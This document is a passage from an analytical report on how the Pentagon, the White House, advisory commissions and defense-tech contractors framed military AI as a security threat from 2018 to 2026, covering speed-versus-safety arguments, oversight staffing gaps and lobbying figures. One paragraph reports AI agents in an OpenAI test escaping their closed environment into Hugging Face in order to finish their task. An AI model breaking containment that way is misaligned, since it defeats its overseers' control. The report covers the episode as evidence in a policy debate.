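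The referent object here extends well beyond the armed forces to allies, prosperity and a whole international order. *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (Axios, 2019) overstates the Pentagon's position in reporting that it had cast Chinese AI weapons as an "existential threat" to that order. Eroding and destabilizing describe a gradual loss of position. The department framed the issue as a threat but did not claim that it called for extraordinary measures. It asked for things that ordinary politics can supply: faster adoption, a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to coordinate the work, steadier money for university research and easier contracting for start-ups.

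The last chapter, on ethics and safety, is closer to risk-based framing. The department promised research into systems that have fewer accidents, resist hacking and show "less unexpected behavior". It also promised to study the "emergent effects" of two or more AI systems interacting, and to talk to other militaries to reduce the chance of "misperception, miscalculation, or accidents". It cited Directive 3000.09, from 2012, which requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

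The chapter was aimed at technology companies and their employees. Google employees had recently refused to support Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to pick out objects in imagery and video, and the department needed companies like Google. Bryson Bort, a cybersecurity executive who commented on the summary for NSI (2019), a security institute at George Mason University, saw a tension between working slowly through such ethical questions and a strategy built around Chinese and Russian threats. The Center for Public Integrity's *Pentagon spells out its rationale for embracing artificial intelligence* describes a department trying to answer two opposite complaints, that it was too careless about AI in weapons and that it was too timid compared with its rivals. The chapter could still be sincere, since the 2012 directive came years before the dispute with Google.

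Over the next few years the Department of Defense turned the chapter into a program called Responsible AI. It adopted ethical principles in February 2020 and published a plan with 64 lines of effort in 2022. In the plan's foreword, the department justified the program partly on the grounds that showing that the military acts lawfully and ethically "helps to eliminate uncertainty and hesitancy" and so "enables us to move faster". The argument is sensible, because soldiers won't use a tool they distrust, but it makes safety a means to adoption. An official who accepts it has less reason to defend a safety measure that only slows things down.

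The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023), which replaced the 2018 strategy, is the calmest in tone of these texts. The only rival it names is China, which it describes as a country to deter. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks wrote in the foreword that the United States had "strong structural advantages" in talent, experience and technology. The goal was "decision advantage", or understanding a battle and acting on that understanding better than the opponent does. The department conceded that wider use of AI would introduce technical vulnerabilities, and planned to manage them "not by flawless forecasting, but by continuous deployment". Its engineers would release systems early and fix small failures as they appeared. This works for faults that appear often and do little damage, but repeated rounds of it may still miss a fault that appears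 only when a capable enemy is trying to provoke it, or only at the scale of a real war.

### "Speed wins"

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the Pentagon's leaders a six-page memorandum headed *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). Hegseth treats military AI as a race, and in one place calls it an "arms race" (Department of War, 2026). He wants to protect an American lead, or "dominance". He names no rival, referring to China and Russia only as "our adversaries" and "the enemy", though a classified annex may be more specific.

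The obstacles he does describe are internal to his department and include rules on data sharing, security approvals, contracting and hiring. He also lists "test and evaluation and certification", but the wording leaves it unclear whether he considers testing an obstacle or something he wants to free up. He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

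This is closer to extraordinary measures than anything in the earlier strategies, since the board exists to get around procedures. It still fits the 1998 account awkwardly, because a secretary can change his department's internal rules without an emergency, and the people he was addressing have to obey him whether or not he has convinced them. The audiences whose agreement he needs are Congress, which provides the money, and the AI companies, which provide the models.

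Hegseth's most quoted judgment is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the aims that its developers or users intend. Hegseth does not estimate either risk or say which failures he means, which could range from a chatbot refusing a lawful request to an armed agent pursuing the wrong goal. The comparison also implies that reducing one risk increases the other. This is often untrue, because a targeting system that misreads its instructions can cause accidents and lose battles.

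Hegseth's orders were mostly about speed. Seven projects had to show results to users within six months. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents to help manage battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (a kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Vendors had to be able to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release, and officials had to report monthly on how fast they were deploying. Hegseth also asked for measures of usage, impact on missions and the "objectivity" of models, but not for a count of errors or accidents.

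Hegseth kept the term Responsible AI but changed its meaning. Under his definition, a supplier that restricts lawful military uses is irresponsible. In a section whose heading includes the words "Out with Utopian Idealism", he told the department to avoid such suppliers' models, along with models that have ideological "tuning". Contracts for AI services were to permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the positive case for the program at its launch, saying "Speed defines victory in the AI era" (quoted in GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*). *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the military's National Defense University, reports Michael's view that the department had historically used too little AI.

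### The company as a danger

President Trump made much of this national policy on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers the intelligence agencies as well as the military and replaces a Biden administration memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first".

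Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". He said competitors, again unnamed, were deploying autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. The newest danger comes from suppliers, and agencies must make sure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can switch off, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that American forces depend on. That clause groups AI companies with hostile states because either could leave soldiers without a working system in a fight. The concern is legitimate, but the clause also covers a company that wants to enforce its own safety limits. The aim is to protect the troops, a lasting American advantage and the constitutional chain of command.

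Trump ordered the defense secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the revision might radically change the American approach to AI in war. Trump also gave agencies 120 days to speed up their purchasing and ordered them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly acted against the policy, though waivers of up to a year were possible.

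NSPM-11 includes more on safety than the January strategy does. Agencies must adopt only AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", test it rigorously and fund research into those qualities. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Loss of control is the absence of that ability, so the memorandum contains the remedy without mentioning the danger. The White House's examples of incidents that agencies should prepare for are malfunctions and attacks by adversaries, and don't include a system that resists correction on its own account. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the memorandum's promises on civil liberties lip service.

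Pentagon officials do name misuse as a danger. The day before Trump signed, Michael said he was worried about the "cyber weapons" that AI companies were releasing, citing Anthropic's model Mythos as an example. Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, reports that Michael told the companies to be "careful and thoughtful" about how others could turn their models into weapons. He was asking them for restraint in what they released to the public while his department was asking them to drop their restrictions on military use. The two requests are compatible if one trusts the military with the tools but not everyone else, as governments usually have with weapons.

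*Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes an October memo from the department on using AI to classify and declassify documents. The memo's drafters called the old procedure, rather than AI, "endangering" to the mission.

### Counting words

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tried to measure differences like these. They collected 25 American texts from government bodies, from technical organizations and experts, and from CNN and *The New York Times*, and tagged passages with thirty codes such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". Their main contrast is between President Biden's 2023 executive order, where "regulation" far outweighs "militarization", and the report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, where "militarization" outweighs "regulation". "Risk" alone accounted for 42 percent of the codings in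 Biden's order. They counted 696 references to China in the commission's report.

They also counted how often two codes fell on the same passage. Their totals for the whole collection include these:

| | Risk | Threat | Catastrophic | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 106 | 14 | 41 | 13 |
| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 19 | 1 |
| Militarization | 27 | 11 | 0 | 18 |

In 25 texts, no passage tagged as about militarization was also about catastrophe, whereas "control" and "catastrophic" appeared together 41 times. The people who wrote about armies seem to have had a separate discussion from those who wrote about disaster.

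These numbers don't support much more than that. The collection has only 25 texts, and their lengths vary from the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 to book-length documents that dominate any pooled total. The article doesn't define its codes, so "control" might mean export control, arms control or control over a machine. The newest texts date from 2024, so the collection misses the whole turn described above. The biggest problem for anyone interested in the military is that the article's references include no Defense Department strategy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells base their conclusions about defense bodies largely on an advisory commission and a Congressional Research Service report.

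They suggest that either an institution's mandate or the party in power may shape how it talks about AI, though they consider the evidence for the second explanation inconclusive. Neither explanation alone accounts well for the department's own strategies. Its mandate stayed the same from 2018 to 2026 while its language changed a great deal, and both the long safety chapter and the dismissal of "imperfect alignment" came from administrations led by Donald Trump. Genre probably explains some of the difference, since the first text was a brochure meant to win over outsiders and the second was a set of orders to subordinates.

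### September 2026

The two conversations came together in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that people inside the industry believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". In his posts, he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing to build AI systems that improve themselves and surpass people, and of gambling with everyone's lives. The first post had more than 150 million views when Michael responded to it on September 10 at a defense industry conference in Washington.

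"It's easy to get caught up in this sort of doom loop," Michael said, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). He mentioned fears of mass unemployment, data centers, change and the destruction of humanity, and called Coxon's post "all the fears that have coalesced in one well-written tweet". He said the free market, cooperation across the industry and contact with the government could reduce the harms.

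In securitization theory, this is an attempt at desecuritization, because Michael treated a claim about human survival as a matter for markets and ordinary consultation. It is a weak answer to Coxon, since explaining why people are afraid doesn't show that they are wrong, and markets tend to do little about harms that fall mostly on people outside the transaction. Michael still used security language in the same appearance, insisting that Anthropic remained a risk to the military's supply chain. The Pentagon had imposed that designation after the company asked for extra safeguards on military use of its models. Michael said the department needed software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way", and had already moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic.

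The argument then widened from one post to whether AI development in general should slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had supported him. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink replied that winning the AI race was probably among the most important things the country had to do, militarily and economically, and that the United States could not lose it. *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* (2026), the Hungarian newspaper Népszava's account of reporting by Politico, says the Pentagon opposed slowing down because it would give adversaries an opening. Trump agreed and called the fears unfounded, saying people would keep control of advanced AI.

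Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, objected that an AI system could escape control and break into other systems at the Pentagon just as it could anywhere else. He said the department can be very good at assessing risks but had so far avoided assessing this one. Such an escape had happened in July, when AI agents in an OpenAI test broke out of their closed environment and into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data, because they could not complete their task otherwise. The incident was far less serious than extinction, but it is evidence against the assurance that people will simply remain in control.

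A week later, the Pentagon's top AI officer responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). "Unilateral disarmament" comes from the nuclear debates of the Cold War, when it meant giving up weapons while the other side kept its own. This is a good objection to the United States stopping alone, but it doesn't apply to an agreement that also binds China, because that would be mutual. The term also implies that commercial AI models are weapons, and that a company disarms the country if it delays training its next model.

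### Is delay the greater risk?

The department's case, pieced together from several documents, is stronger than its slogans suggest. Rivals are investing in AI, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress and has no financial interest in weapons, opens a critical report by writing that these investments threaten global security. If those rivals also care less about oversight, as Trump's memorandum asserts, an American pause would leave the most capable military AI with the least careful governments. Waiting could also lead to avoidable deaths. The 2018 summary argued that more accurate military assessments could reduce civilian casualties and that AI could alert the operators of aircraft, ships and vehicles to hidden dangers. And a military that first uses a technology in the middle of a war is likely to use it badly, which is a reason to start learning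 early.

Hegseth claimed that delay does more harm than error, but this evidence shows only that delay does harm. None of the public texts gives a figure for rivals' AI capabilities or for how long a pause would have to last before it mattered. Hegseth also wrote that the United States was already ahead. The dates in his memorandum are deadlines for his own staff, and it contains nothing that could disprove the warning about falling behind, as the photographs of 1961 disproved the missile gap. Cold War analysts who treated overestimating the enemy as a low-risk precaution ignored the harm it could do. Hegseth's ranking similarly leaves out the possibility that haste could speed up the race.

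The argument also conflates how quickly the military adopts existing models with how quickly companies build more powerful ones. Coxon's warning was about the second. A company could hold back its next model while the Pentagon kept fielding the current one, and the country would lose ground only if rivals used the pause to catch up in development.

Critics of the department tend to read the record as that of an institution which talks up the danger from rivals and talks down the danger from AI itself. Setting out the texts by danger shows where this is right:

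| | Falling behind | An adversary's AI | Misuse | Unreliable systems | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy of 2018 | Yes, with a list of costs | China and Russia | Rivals' disregard for human rights | Yes, a full chapter | No, though "unexpected behavior" comes near |
| Strategy of 2023 | Mildly | China | No | Yes, to be fixed through use | No |
| Strategy of January 2026 | Yes, above all else | Nameless | No | "Imperfect alignment", as the lesser risk | Only if "alignment" includes it |
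| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Yes | Nameless | Censorship, unlawful surveillance | Yes, with orders to test | No, but AI must be "controllable" |
| Officials, June to September 2026 | Yes | Yes | "Cyber weapons" | Hardly | Michael and Trump dismiss it |

Falling behind appears in every row, and loss of control never appears as a danger in its own right, so the critics are partly right. But the department wrote about faults in AI for years as an engineering problem, and NSPM-11 still requires testing. The January strategy is the exception, and it also contains the most direct instructions for officers. Loss of control may be missing because militaries plan against opponents, rather than because anyone suppressed it. A commercial system that escapes its maker has no territory or armed forces to plan against. Michael's remarks in September are harder to excuse this way, because by then someone had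 raised the danger with him directly.

### Seven empty posts

Money and staff are a better guide to priorities than speeches. On October 14, 2026, the GAO published a report on the progress of the Pentagon's Responsible AI program. The office that runs it had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the 2022 plan were still incomplete in April. Meanwhile, the department counted 378 uses of AI across its branches.

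The working council through which those branches share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told the auditors that they had run into problems during the gap that the council could have helped with, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's summary of the findings. The Air Force, for instance, was building its own rules for AI and struggled to find out what others were doing.

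The January strategy is not to blame for all of this. The council stopped meeting under Biden, more than a year before Hegseth's memorandum, and started again the same month the department placed its AI office under Michael, the official who later spoke of a doom loop. A little over half of the plan's lines of effort were complete by April, and an office can struggle to hire even when no one wants it to fail. Still, the empty posts mattered, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* recommends that the department address the staffing and give the council a written charter. The department agreed to both.

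The program's task is to make military AI safe and trustworthy, so the shortage affects the risk from unreliable systems much more than the risk of extinction. This is more awkward for the Pentagon, because unreliability is the danger its own strategies had acknowledged since 2018. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Oliverio that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because the tests that catch a dangerous fault also show soldiers what a system can and can't do. If he is right, the seven empty posts were slowing the adoption that Hegseth wanted to speed up.

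## How do contractors, investors and advisory commissions describe the threat?

Technology companies were complaining that the Pentagon moves too slowly years before Hegseth did, partly to win sales. They and their investors warn that China may overtake the United States in AI and that American officials may buy too slowly to prevent it. Two commissions that advise Congress have made the same case at greater length. Most of them want money, easier contracts or both, and some also want the government to have more authority.

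Legislators encounter the claim in commissioners' reports, executives' testimony, letters from trade bodies and lobbyists' visits to congressional offices. They also encounter it at events held by think tanks with donors or trustees from the industry. The same people use several of these channels, sometimes in the same year.

### The commission of 2021

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was vice chair. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work told Congress and the president that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era".

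NSCAI's *Final Report*, published in March 2021, warned that China could become the world's leader in AI within ten years if trends did not change, and that American forces could lose their technical edge in the same period. It also said that people would be too slow to stop AI-driven cyberattacks, drone swarms or missiles without AI of their own. The commissioners called these dangers a "window of vulnerability", a phrase that American hawks had used about Soviet missiles around 1980.

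In response, the commissioners wanted the government to double its non-defense spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Schmidt and Work added perhaps $35 billion for chip factories and expected "hundreds of billions in federal spending". The commissioners wanted the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025. They also asked for new authority, including a White House technology council and stronger export controls. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, which they considered neither feasible nor in the American interest, but they wanted more testing and a promise from Russia and China that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons.

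Schmidt and Work explained why the reforms could not wait by quoting Henry Kissinger's remark that leaders have the most room to act when they know the least. That is often true of new technology, but anyone can use it to avoid giving evidence for a warning. The forecast about China is also hard to test, because the commissioners can credit the reforms if the United States stays ahead and say they were right if it falls behind.

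Several of the fifteen members worked for companies that sell AI or the computing power it needs. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andrew Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer and Andrew Moore led AI at Google's cloud division. The commission proposed a national research infrastructure built partly from cloud computing, which all four companies sell. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded the same four a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, as Toh and Ayoub (2026) note in *The Business of Military AI*, a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. The contract is weak evidence that the members were serving their employers, because the department had announced its plan to buy commercial cloud services in 2018, well before the commission reported, and few other American companies were big enough to do the work. Schmidt and Work also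 worried in their letter that "only a few big companies" and powerful states would be able to afford the largest breakthroughs, a concern that a lobbyist for those companies would not have raised.

Schmidt's own interests drew the most criticism. In December 2022 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the defense secretary about press reports that companies Schmidt had invested in had won multimillion-dollar Pentagon contracts. Her office wrote that he and his business partners had put more than $2 billion into AI companies (*Senator Warren Questions DoD on Former Google CEO's Conflicts of Interest*, 2022). On a form for a House hearing, Schmidt (2023) listed some of the many companies he served as a director, officer or adviser, including SandboxAQ, Civis Analytics and Rebellion Defense. According to EPIC, a privacy group, his disclosure to the commission ran to 38 pages, and the government withheld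 all of it in response to a freedom-of-information request.

The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, points to reports that a Schmidt foundation held shares in the Chinese companies Tencent and Alibaba, and thinks this conflicts with Schmidt's warnings about Chinese AI. It does, but it also weakens the simplest explanation for those warnings, that he hoped to profit from them, since tighter American controls on technology for China were more likely to lower the value of those shares than to raise it.

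### From the report into law

On 12 March 2021, after the report was published, Work (2021) repeated a sentence from its executive summary at a House hearing, saying that this was "not a time for incremental toggles to federal research budgets". On its website, Booz Allen, a large government contractor, quoted the report's warning that America was not prepared and added that AI was no longer a "luxury good".

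Legislators used the report too. In 2021, Senator Michael Bennet's press release on his proposed amendments to a technology bill said that they "draw on recommendations" from the commission, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*. Toh and Ayoub write that more than 100 of the commission's recommendations became law that year with support from both parties. Bennet's press release is the best evidence of influence for any of the texts discussed here, because in it a legislator named his source. But Congress had created the commission to get recommendations from it. In the terms of securitization theory, Congress was the enabling audience and had itself requested the warning, so it was probably easier to persuade than most audiences.

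After the commission closed, Schmidt, Work and its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private successor that Schmidt's own fund pays for. Even if no conflict of interest is proven, the project depends on a donor who invests in AI, whereas Congress gave the commission its task and could read its conclusions as the answer to a public question. EPIC objects to a blog post in which the project attributed protective AI rules to "FOMO" (fear of missing out) and "virtue signaling".

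### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission has advised Congress since 2000 on how trade with China affects national security. Its *2024 Report to Congress*, published in November 2024, makes a new top recommendation, "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as people can.

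The commissioners wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, with money for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies". They also wanted the defense secretary to give AI equipment a "DX Rating", the highest priority in a system that lets the Pentagon make suppliers fill its orders before anyone else's.

Under the 1998 account of securitization, this recommendation comes much closer to calling for extraordinary measures than anything the NSCAI proposed. It is modeled on a secret wartime weapons program, and the rating would make suppliers serve civilian customers last. But the recommendation includes no account of the threat. It does not describe any Chinese program to build AGI, and the full report, which is almost 800 pages long, mentions AGI only where it recommends an American program. One of the commissioners, Jacob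 Helberg, did make a claim about China in an interview, telling the Reuters journalists Martina and Tong (2024) that "China is racing towards AGI." China's government had announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, but that industrial ambition does not show that it had started a crash program for AGI.

The commissioners also defined AGI in two ways in the same sentence, as AI "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains and as AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task. These are very different goals, so Congress could not have known when the program had succeeded. The recommendation includes no step for keeping such a system under control, although the commissioners wanted it to be more capable than any person.

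Helberg had several jobs at once. The Milken Institute's short biography, *Jacob Helberg*, lists him as a senior adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, an early investor in technology companies, a commissioner from 2022 to 2024 and the founder of the Hill & Valley Forum, which brings technology executives together with legislators. In May 2024 he gathered more than 100 technology chiefs and investors in Washington, including Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, for an event that NYU's *A.I. Leaders Press Advantage With Congress as China Tensions Rise* (2024) describes as "drumming up more hawkishness" toward Chinese AI. Helberg is now an under secretary of state.

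This is very clear evidence of a vested interest, but Helberg had only one of twelve votes, and the commission approved the report unanimously. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg observes in *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations* that the commission's proposals "are often not acted upon". The commissioners also do not always ask for money. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens with a request for a single agency with authority over export controls and sanctions.

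### An "undeclared state of emergency"

Palantir sells software that combines and analyzes data for armies, intelligence agencies and businesses. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has probably done more than anyone else in the industry to present slow purchasing as an emergency. In September 2024, he told the House Armed Services Committee, "We are in a state of emergency" (Sankar, 2024, *Statement by Shyam Sankar*). Six weeks later he published "The Defense Reformation", an essay with eighteen theses in imitation of Martin Luther, which calls the situation "an undeclared state of emergency".

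AI is only a small part of the danger Sankar describes. He argues that the West has lost the power to deter its enemies, citing Ukraine, Israel, attacks on American bases and Chinese pressure on Taiwan. China now leads the world in mass production, as the United States did in the Second World War, and American forces would have only days' worth of ammunition in a major war. He blames the Pentagon's monopsony, meaning its position as the only buyer in the market. At a 1993 dinner later known as the Last Supper, officials warned defense companies that many of them would not survive the coming budget cuts. Companies that did little except defense work received 6 percent of spending on major weapons before the Berlin Wall fell and receive 86 percent today. Companies with other customers left, and in his view they took most of the inventive engineers with them.

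At least one of his figures is misleading. He writes that the government cut defense spending by 67 percent after the Cold War. Weapons purchases fell by about that much from their 1980s peak, but total military spending fell by only about a third.

Sankar mostly used the language of survival to argue for procurement reform, though he also praised "the kind of healthy rule-breaking that crisis often requires". His proposals are rather ordinary for an emergency, and a congressional committee could debate them all at its usual speed. He wants fixed prices in place of contracts that pay a company's costs plus a fee. He also wants officials to buy existing commercial software before they build their own, to move money between projects in two months instead of two years, and to let regional commanders control a small share of the budget.

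Some of the proposed remedies fit the threat better than others. If the problem is too few shells and ships, more competition among manufacturers might help, but better software won't make up for a lack of ammunition. Sankar asked the House committee to pay for more soldiers to use the Maven Smart System, a program for viewing the battlefield and choosing targets. He does not mention in his written statement that Palantir makes it. In another thesis, he called the worry that companies might switch off their products in wartime "fearmongering". Less than two years later, Trump's NSPM-11 ordered agencies to guard against that possibility.

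Sankar's phrase spread beyond his essay. Defense One's *Eighteen ways Palantir wants the Pentagon to change* (2024) covered the theses in an interview. Sankar (2025) attached the whole essay to his *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee*, so it reached the senators who oversee the Pentagon. He repeated the phrase at a Hudson Institute event on advice for the incoming national security team. He is a trustee of the think tank, and when he published a book in 2026, its staff used "this undeclared state of emergency" as their own description in the announcement, Hudson Institute's *Mobilize*.

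None of this proves that Sankar changed a senator's mind. He began his Senate testimony by praising a report and a bill that the committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, had already written on the same subject. Wicker may have invited him because they agreed.

Trade bodies make the case in drier language. In 2023 the Software in Defense Coalition wrote to the same Senate committee that the Pentagon had failed to use "other transaction" agreements "to their fullest extent", according to *The rise of the military-technology complex*, a July 2026 investigation by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. These agreements let officials buy faster and without following the standard contracting rules, but Frank Kendall, a former head of Pentagon purchasing, told the Bulletin that they are also the perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals. The Silicon Valley Defense Group, which ranks privately held defense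 companies, reported in 2026 that "more has changed in the past year" than in any comparable period since the movement began. Its report describes the sector as a success because it assesses companies' prospects, while the coalition needed to give legislators a problem to solve.

### A company that declares its interest

Onebrief sells AI software for planning military operations. In July 2026 one of its executives, Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, published an argument that shows unusually clearly how a company gets from a danger to a budget request:

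1. President Trump has ordered the armed forces to adopt AI quickly, and Lackey considers the strategy sound.
2. Commands mostly buy such software from their operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training and repairs.
3. The war with Iran, which began on February 28, has drained those accounts, and the Navy is already cutting exercises and flight hours.
4. In June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money, of which $67.1 billion was for defense, but none of it was specifically for AI software.
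5. Congress should therefore add "an explicit line for AI software procurement".

Lackey writes that "we at Onebrief do have a commercial interest" in this money, and says he wants the accounts refilled whether Onebrief or a competitor gets the orders. The disclosure is fair, but a larger market would help Onebrief even if its rivals won most of the new contracts.

The article does fairly well on the five questions drawn from the earlier cases. It makes clear who gains, and it links most of its figures to public sources. Its case for the remedy is weaker, because the figures show that commanders are short of money but not that software deserves protection ahead of flight hours. For that, the article relies on the president's orders. Lackey did not have to persuade anyone that slow adoption is dangerous, because Trump and Hegseth had already declared it so. The contractor took the threat claim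 from the government and used it to ask for funding.

### What the critics have counted

Three groups of critics have tried to measure how much the industry stands to gain. In a 2024 paper for Brown University's Costs of War Project, the anthropologist Roberto González added up the five largest military contracts with major technology companies from 2018 to 2022. Common Dreams reports his total as at least $53 billion. He added up contract ceilings, the most the government may spend, and actual payments can be far lower. A 2018 Army contract with Microsoft for augmented-reality headsets had a ceiling of $22 billion, but Toh and Ayoub report that the work produced no effective prototype and that the Army reassigned the contract to Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons.

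Revenue is a better measure. Toh and Ayoub calculated it from procurement records for the 2025 fiscal year and also give each company's lobbying costs for 2025. Dividing one by the other gives the last column:

| | Defense revenue | Lobbying | Lobbying per $1,000 of defense revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $76 billion | $11.7 million | $0.15 |
| RTX | $35 billion | $10.6 million | $0.30 |
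| Anduril | $912 million | $1.7 million | $1.86 |
| Palantir | $903 million | $4.4 million | $4.87 |

The older contractors still spend more on lobbying, but the newcomers spend far more for their size. The last column overstates this gap because some of Palantir's lobbying surely concerns its other customers. Still, Palantir spent about twice as much as it did in 2020 and Anduril about three times as much, while the two older companies spent slightly less.

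The Bulletin looked at nine AI companies with recent Pentagon awards or large stakes in companies that had them. The Pentagon had earmarked more than $5.8 billion for their work in the last fiscal year. Their spending on defense lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million over a decade. Campaign contributions from the companies and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy rose by about 60 percent between 2022 and 2024. The Bulletin's writer, Bernice Yeung, calls these sums modest compared with those of the five biggest contractors. Like Lackey, she declares an interest, as she expects a payment from Anthropic in a copyright settlement.

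People also move between the companies and the government. Michael Obadal left Anduril to become under secretary of the Army, promising to give up his remaining stock and stay out of most matters that affect the company's finances. Christian Brose moved the other way, from staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee to chief strategy officer of Anduril. In 2025 the Army commissioned Sankar and three other technology executives as reserve lieutenant colonels to advise it on AI. The Army says they will have no part in its contracts, but Toh and Ayoub point out that their advice could still lead the Army to use more of what their companies sell.

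Phenomenal World's *Defense Dividends* (2026) reports that venture capital deals in defense technology rose from $27 billion in 2024 to $50 billion in 2025. It argues that private finance both responds to rivalry between great powers and feeds it. Some investors do not need America to win that rivalry. BlackRock and Vanguard, two huge American asset managers, own shares in American weapons makers and have each invested about $1.9 billion in Chinese military companies that the US government has blacklisted.

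### Under one percent

The industry has a good answer to part of this criticism. Lackey cites a Reagan Foundation report card showing that the new defense technology companies receive less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's contract dollars. The critics' own figures are similar. The Bulletin's $5.8 billion is about 0.6 percent of a budget of nearly $1 trillion, and Lockheed Martin alone earned roughly forty times as much from defense as Palantir and Anduril together. If these companies have been using fear to sell their products to Washington, their sales are still small.

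But companies that hold a small share of government contracts today can still have a large interest in future ones. Between 2016 and 2025, Palantir's defense revenue typically grew by 54 percent a year and Anduril's by 143 percent. In February 2026 investors valued Palantir at $324 billion, more than four of the five biggest traditional contractors. Toh and Ayoub attribute both companies' high valuations to the expectation that their government revenue will keep growing. Lackey similarly writes that investors "expect returns" and that most of these companies depend on government contracts to earn them.

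Defenders of the industry can also point out that Pentagon leaders complained about slow purchasing before some of today's contractors existed. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said on September 10, 2001 that Pentagon rules had become so burdensome that many businesses refused to work with it. Palantir was founded in 2003 and Anduril in 2017. In 2015 Defense Secretary Ash Carter went to Stanford University to ask technology companies for help. His deputy, Robert Work, was already arguing that the military needed AI to stay ahead of China and Russia. These men were buyers, so the sellers could not have invented the complaint about slow purchasing. The claim that China is racing to build AGI has no similar early record among buyers.

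The order of events proves less when the warning comes from a company, because a company has to make its case before it gets a contract. The critics' argument has the same problem. Toh and Ayoub believe that presenting AI as the difference between winning and losing a war has "contributed to a push for shortcuts in acquisition and testing". This is plausible, and Pentagon leaders have since adopted much of what Sankar asked for. But officials already wanted many of the same changes before he wrote, and in a defense law for 2016, Congress made it easier to turn "other transaction" prototypes into large production contracts. Lobbying records and share prices show that the companies had a reason to push. To show that the push worked, critics would need a statement from the person who made the decision about where the idea came from, as in Bennet's press release.

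Even basic facts about many contracts are missing. In 2024 the Pentagon made about 7,400 awards, worth $18 billion, under "other transaction" agreements. It sends Congress a list every year but does not publish it, and its inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department did not know how many of these agreements it had.

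## How do campaigners use the language of security?

Contractors who warn about AI usually want the government to buy something. Campaigners also talk about arms races and survival, but most want governments and companies to show restraint. One movement opposes weapons that choose their own targets, and a younger one fears loss of control over AI in general. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit, are prominent in both.

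### The campaign against killer robots

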